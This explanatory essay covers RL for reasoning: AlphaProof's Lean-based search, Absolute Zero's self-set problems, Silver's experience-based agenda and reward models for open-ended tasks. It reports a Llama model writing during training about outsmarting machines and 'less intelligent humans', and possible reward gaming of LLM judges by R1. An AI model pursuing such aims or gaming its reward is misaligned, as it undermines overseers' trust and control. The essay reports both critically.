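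In AlphaProof, a state consists of the known facts and the goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command such as "use induction on n". The proof checker Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the goals that remain, so AlphaProof can't carry on from a false step as an ordinary language model can. AlphaProof still has to choose among an enormous number of possible tactics, so its advantage comes from Lean's exact feedback rather than from having few options.

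In AlphaProof, a network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how hard the remaining goals are. Unlike AlphaZero's search, AlphaProof's has to handle tactics that split a goal into several. It needs only one working tactic for each goal, but it has to prove every goal that the tactic leaves. For example, to prove a formula for every whole number by induction, it has to prove the formula for the first number and prove that each case implies the next. The search values a tactic by the hardest goal it leaves, because a single hopeless goal makes the tactic useless.

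AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems to practise on. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, a system based on Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even an inaccurate translation can be useful practice, because it is usually a meaningful statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. A component called the matchmaker chooses which statements to attempt. AlphaProof searches for proofs, Lean checks them, and the network trains on the successful ones, which helps it find harder proofs in the next round.

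AlphaProof does more RL at test time for the hardest problems. It trains on many variations of each problem, such as special cases, before returning to the original, so training and test-time compute are hard to separate.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem. The conditions were easier than a contestant's because people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and some solutions took up to three days. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems, and combinatorics was also a weak subject in the further tests that Hubert and colleagues report.

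A year later, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. These results showed that a system could solve Olympiad problems without the formal search AlphaProof had used the year before.

Google DeepMind has since combined the two approaches. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), language models plan proofs in Lean and can call AlphaProof as a tool. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the agent breaks a proof into smaller goals, sends some of them to AlphaProof, and divides the ones that fail into simpler lemmas. The full system attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. It cost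 a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means about $300 per attempt, each solution cost nearly $12,000, including the failed attempts. That is cheap for research mathematics, but the success rate was only 2.5%.

### Models that write their own problems

Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero an endless supply of games against an opponent of its own strength. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent for language models in *Absolute Zero*, where one model both sets problems and solves them. The problems are about short Python programs, so running the program gives the correct answer.

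Suppose the model writes a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, along with the input [4, 9, 7]. For this input, the program returns 7. The model can then practise three kinds of task. It can predict the output from the program and input. It can find an input that would produce 7, and any input that works counts as correct. It can also try to reconstruct a program from a description and some examples, and the system tests that program on examples the model hasn't seen. Before using a problem, the system checks that the program runs, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice.

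The model earns one reward for solving problems and another for setting them at a useful difficulty. If it solves a proposed problem in a fraction s of several attempts, the reward for proposing it is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This seems to favour problems that the model can barely solve, but those often go unsolved in a small number of attempts and then earn nothing. If the true chance of success is p and the model makes n attempts, the average reward works out as

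$$1 - p - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts at each problem, the average reward is 0.29 if the model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, 0.65 if it has a 25% chance, and 0.10 if it has a 90% chance. The model therefore gets the most reward by setting problems that it solves about a quarter of the time.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method mainly on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Self-play raised the coding version's average score on standard programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-curated questions. But that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5, from which self-play reached only 46.8. The result shows that training on problems a model writes for itself can work about as well as training on human-curated ones, but it doesn't show that self-written problems are better.

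The code-specialized models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, which Zhao and colleagues took as a sign that the method would benefit from scale. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because part of the 14-billion-parameter model's larger gain came from starting with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion one (20.2 against 23.9). After training, it led by only 3.9 points in mathematics.

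The loop also showed signs of stalling. On tasks like those used in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 updates, while the larger ones kept improving. Training the model to set better problems as well as solve them added only 1.4 points over training it just to solve them. The model was shown its earlier problems so that it would avoid repeating them. When these were removed, the overall score fell by 3 points, probably because the new problems were less varied.

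Running code in Python can verify that an answer is correct, but not that the problem is worth solving. An agent that plays Go against itself practises the same game it will later play against others. A model that sets its own problems, however, could drift towards puzzles that are difficult for it but useless to anyone else, and the reward would not prevent this. The model may also fail to set problems that expose its own weaknesses, much as self-play failed to expose KataGo's weakness against large rings of stones.

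Zhao and colleagues noticed another kind of drift in a Llama model, which wrote during training that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment". A few strange passages like this suggest that people should keep monitoring the training loop even when it no longer needs them to supply questions, though the passages don't show that the model had such a goal.

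### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks language models depend too much on human data. He and Richard Sutton argued this in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience, which would eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems. These agents would keep learning for months or years and use world models to predict the consequences of their actions. Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and learning from experience to a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*.

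AlphaGo Zero is the best precedent for this view, since it took less than a day to overtake a network trained on human games. But it practised with the exact rules of Go. A learned world model is only approximate, and OpenAI's robot hand showed how badly a policy can fail when it learns to rely on a simulator's errors. AlphaProof, which Silver also worked on, had exact rules and still needed a million human problems. Absolute Zero needed no human problems, but it started from a model already trained on human text.

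Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion by April 2026, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Its new hires include Lasse Espeholt, first author on the IMPALA paper, and Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on AlphaStar (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). The company wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game agents. Its funding shows that investors trust Silver's record, but is not evidence of whether those methods will work outside games.

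Others who moved from RL agents to language models drew different lessons. Noam Brown built champion poker programs before he worked on o1 at OpenAI. In a 2024 TED AI talk, he said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand had helped as much as scaling up the model and its training 100,000-fold. This supports the comparison with AlphaGo on test-time compute, though poker, like Go, has exact rules and a clear score. Jerry Tworek worked on OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand and later on its reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he has since left to start his own company and, like Silver, considers continuous learning one of the last missing pieces.

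### Tasks without a checker

The comparison with AlphaGo is weakest for tasks such as writing, where no program can check whether an answer is good. DeepSeek called this an open problem. It found two kinds of reward that were hard to exploit: fixed rules, and a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. The second works well for answers of a phrase or a sentence, but not for long or open-ended writing, which has no single correct answer.

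R1's final training stage, which included some RL with learned rewards for open-ended tasks, raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well answers please users, from 62.1% to 87.6%. Its AIME score rose by less than two points. RL can therefore improve scores on open-ended tasks, but it is unclear how much the answers themselves improved. A language model judges the answers in AlpacaEval, and DeepSeek had also used a language model's judgements to train its reward model. Both language models may rate the same kinds of answers highly, and R1 may have learned to produce those kinds of answers.

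Some tasks fall in between, because experts can check a result even when a program can't. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI reasoning model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in 2026, and that the mathematician Tim Gowers called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Experts can confirm one important proof, but they can't grade the millions of answers that a large RL run produces. Lean can grade that many, but it can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. The clearest gains from RL in 2026 are still in mathematics and programming, and they give little indication of how much the same training would improve essays or advice.
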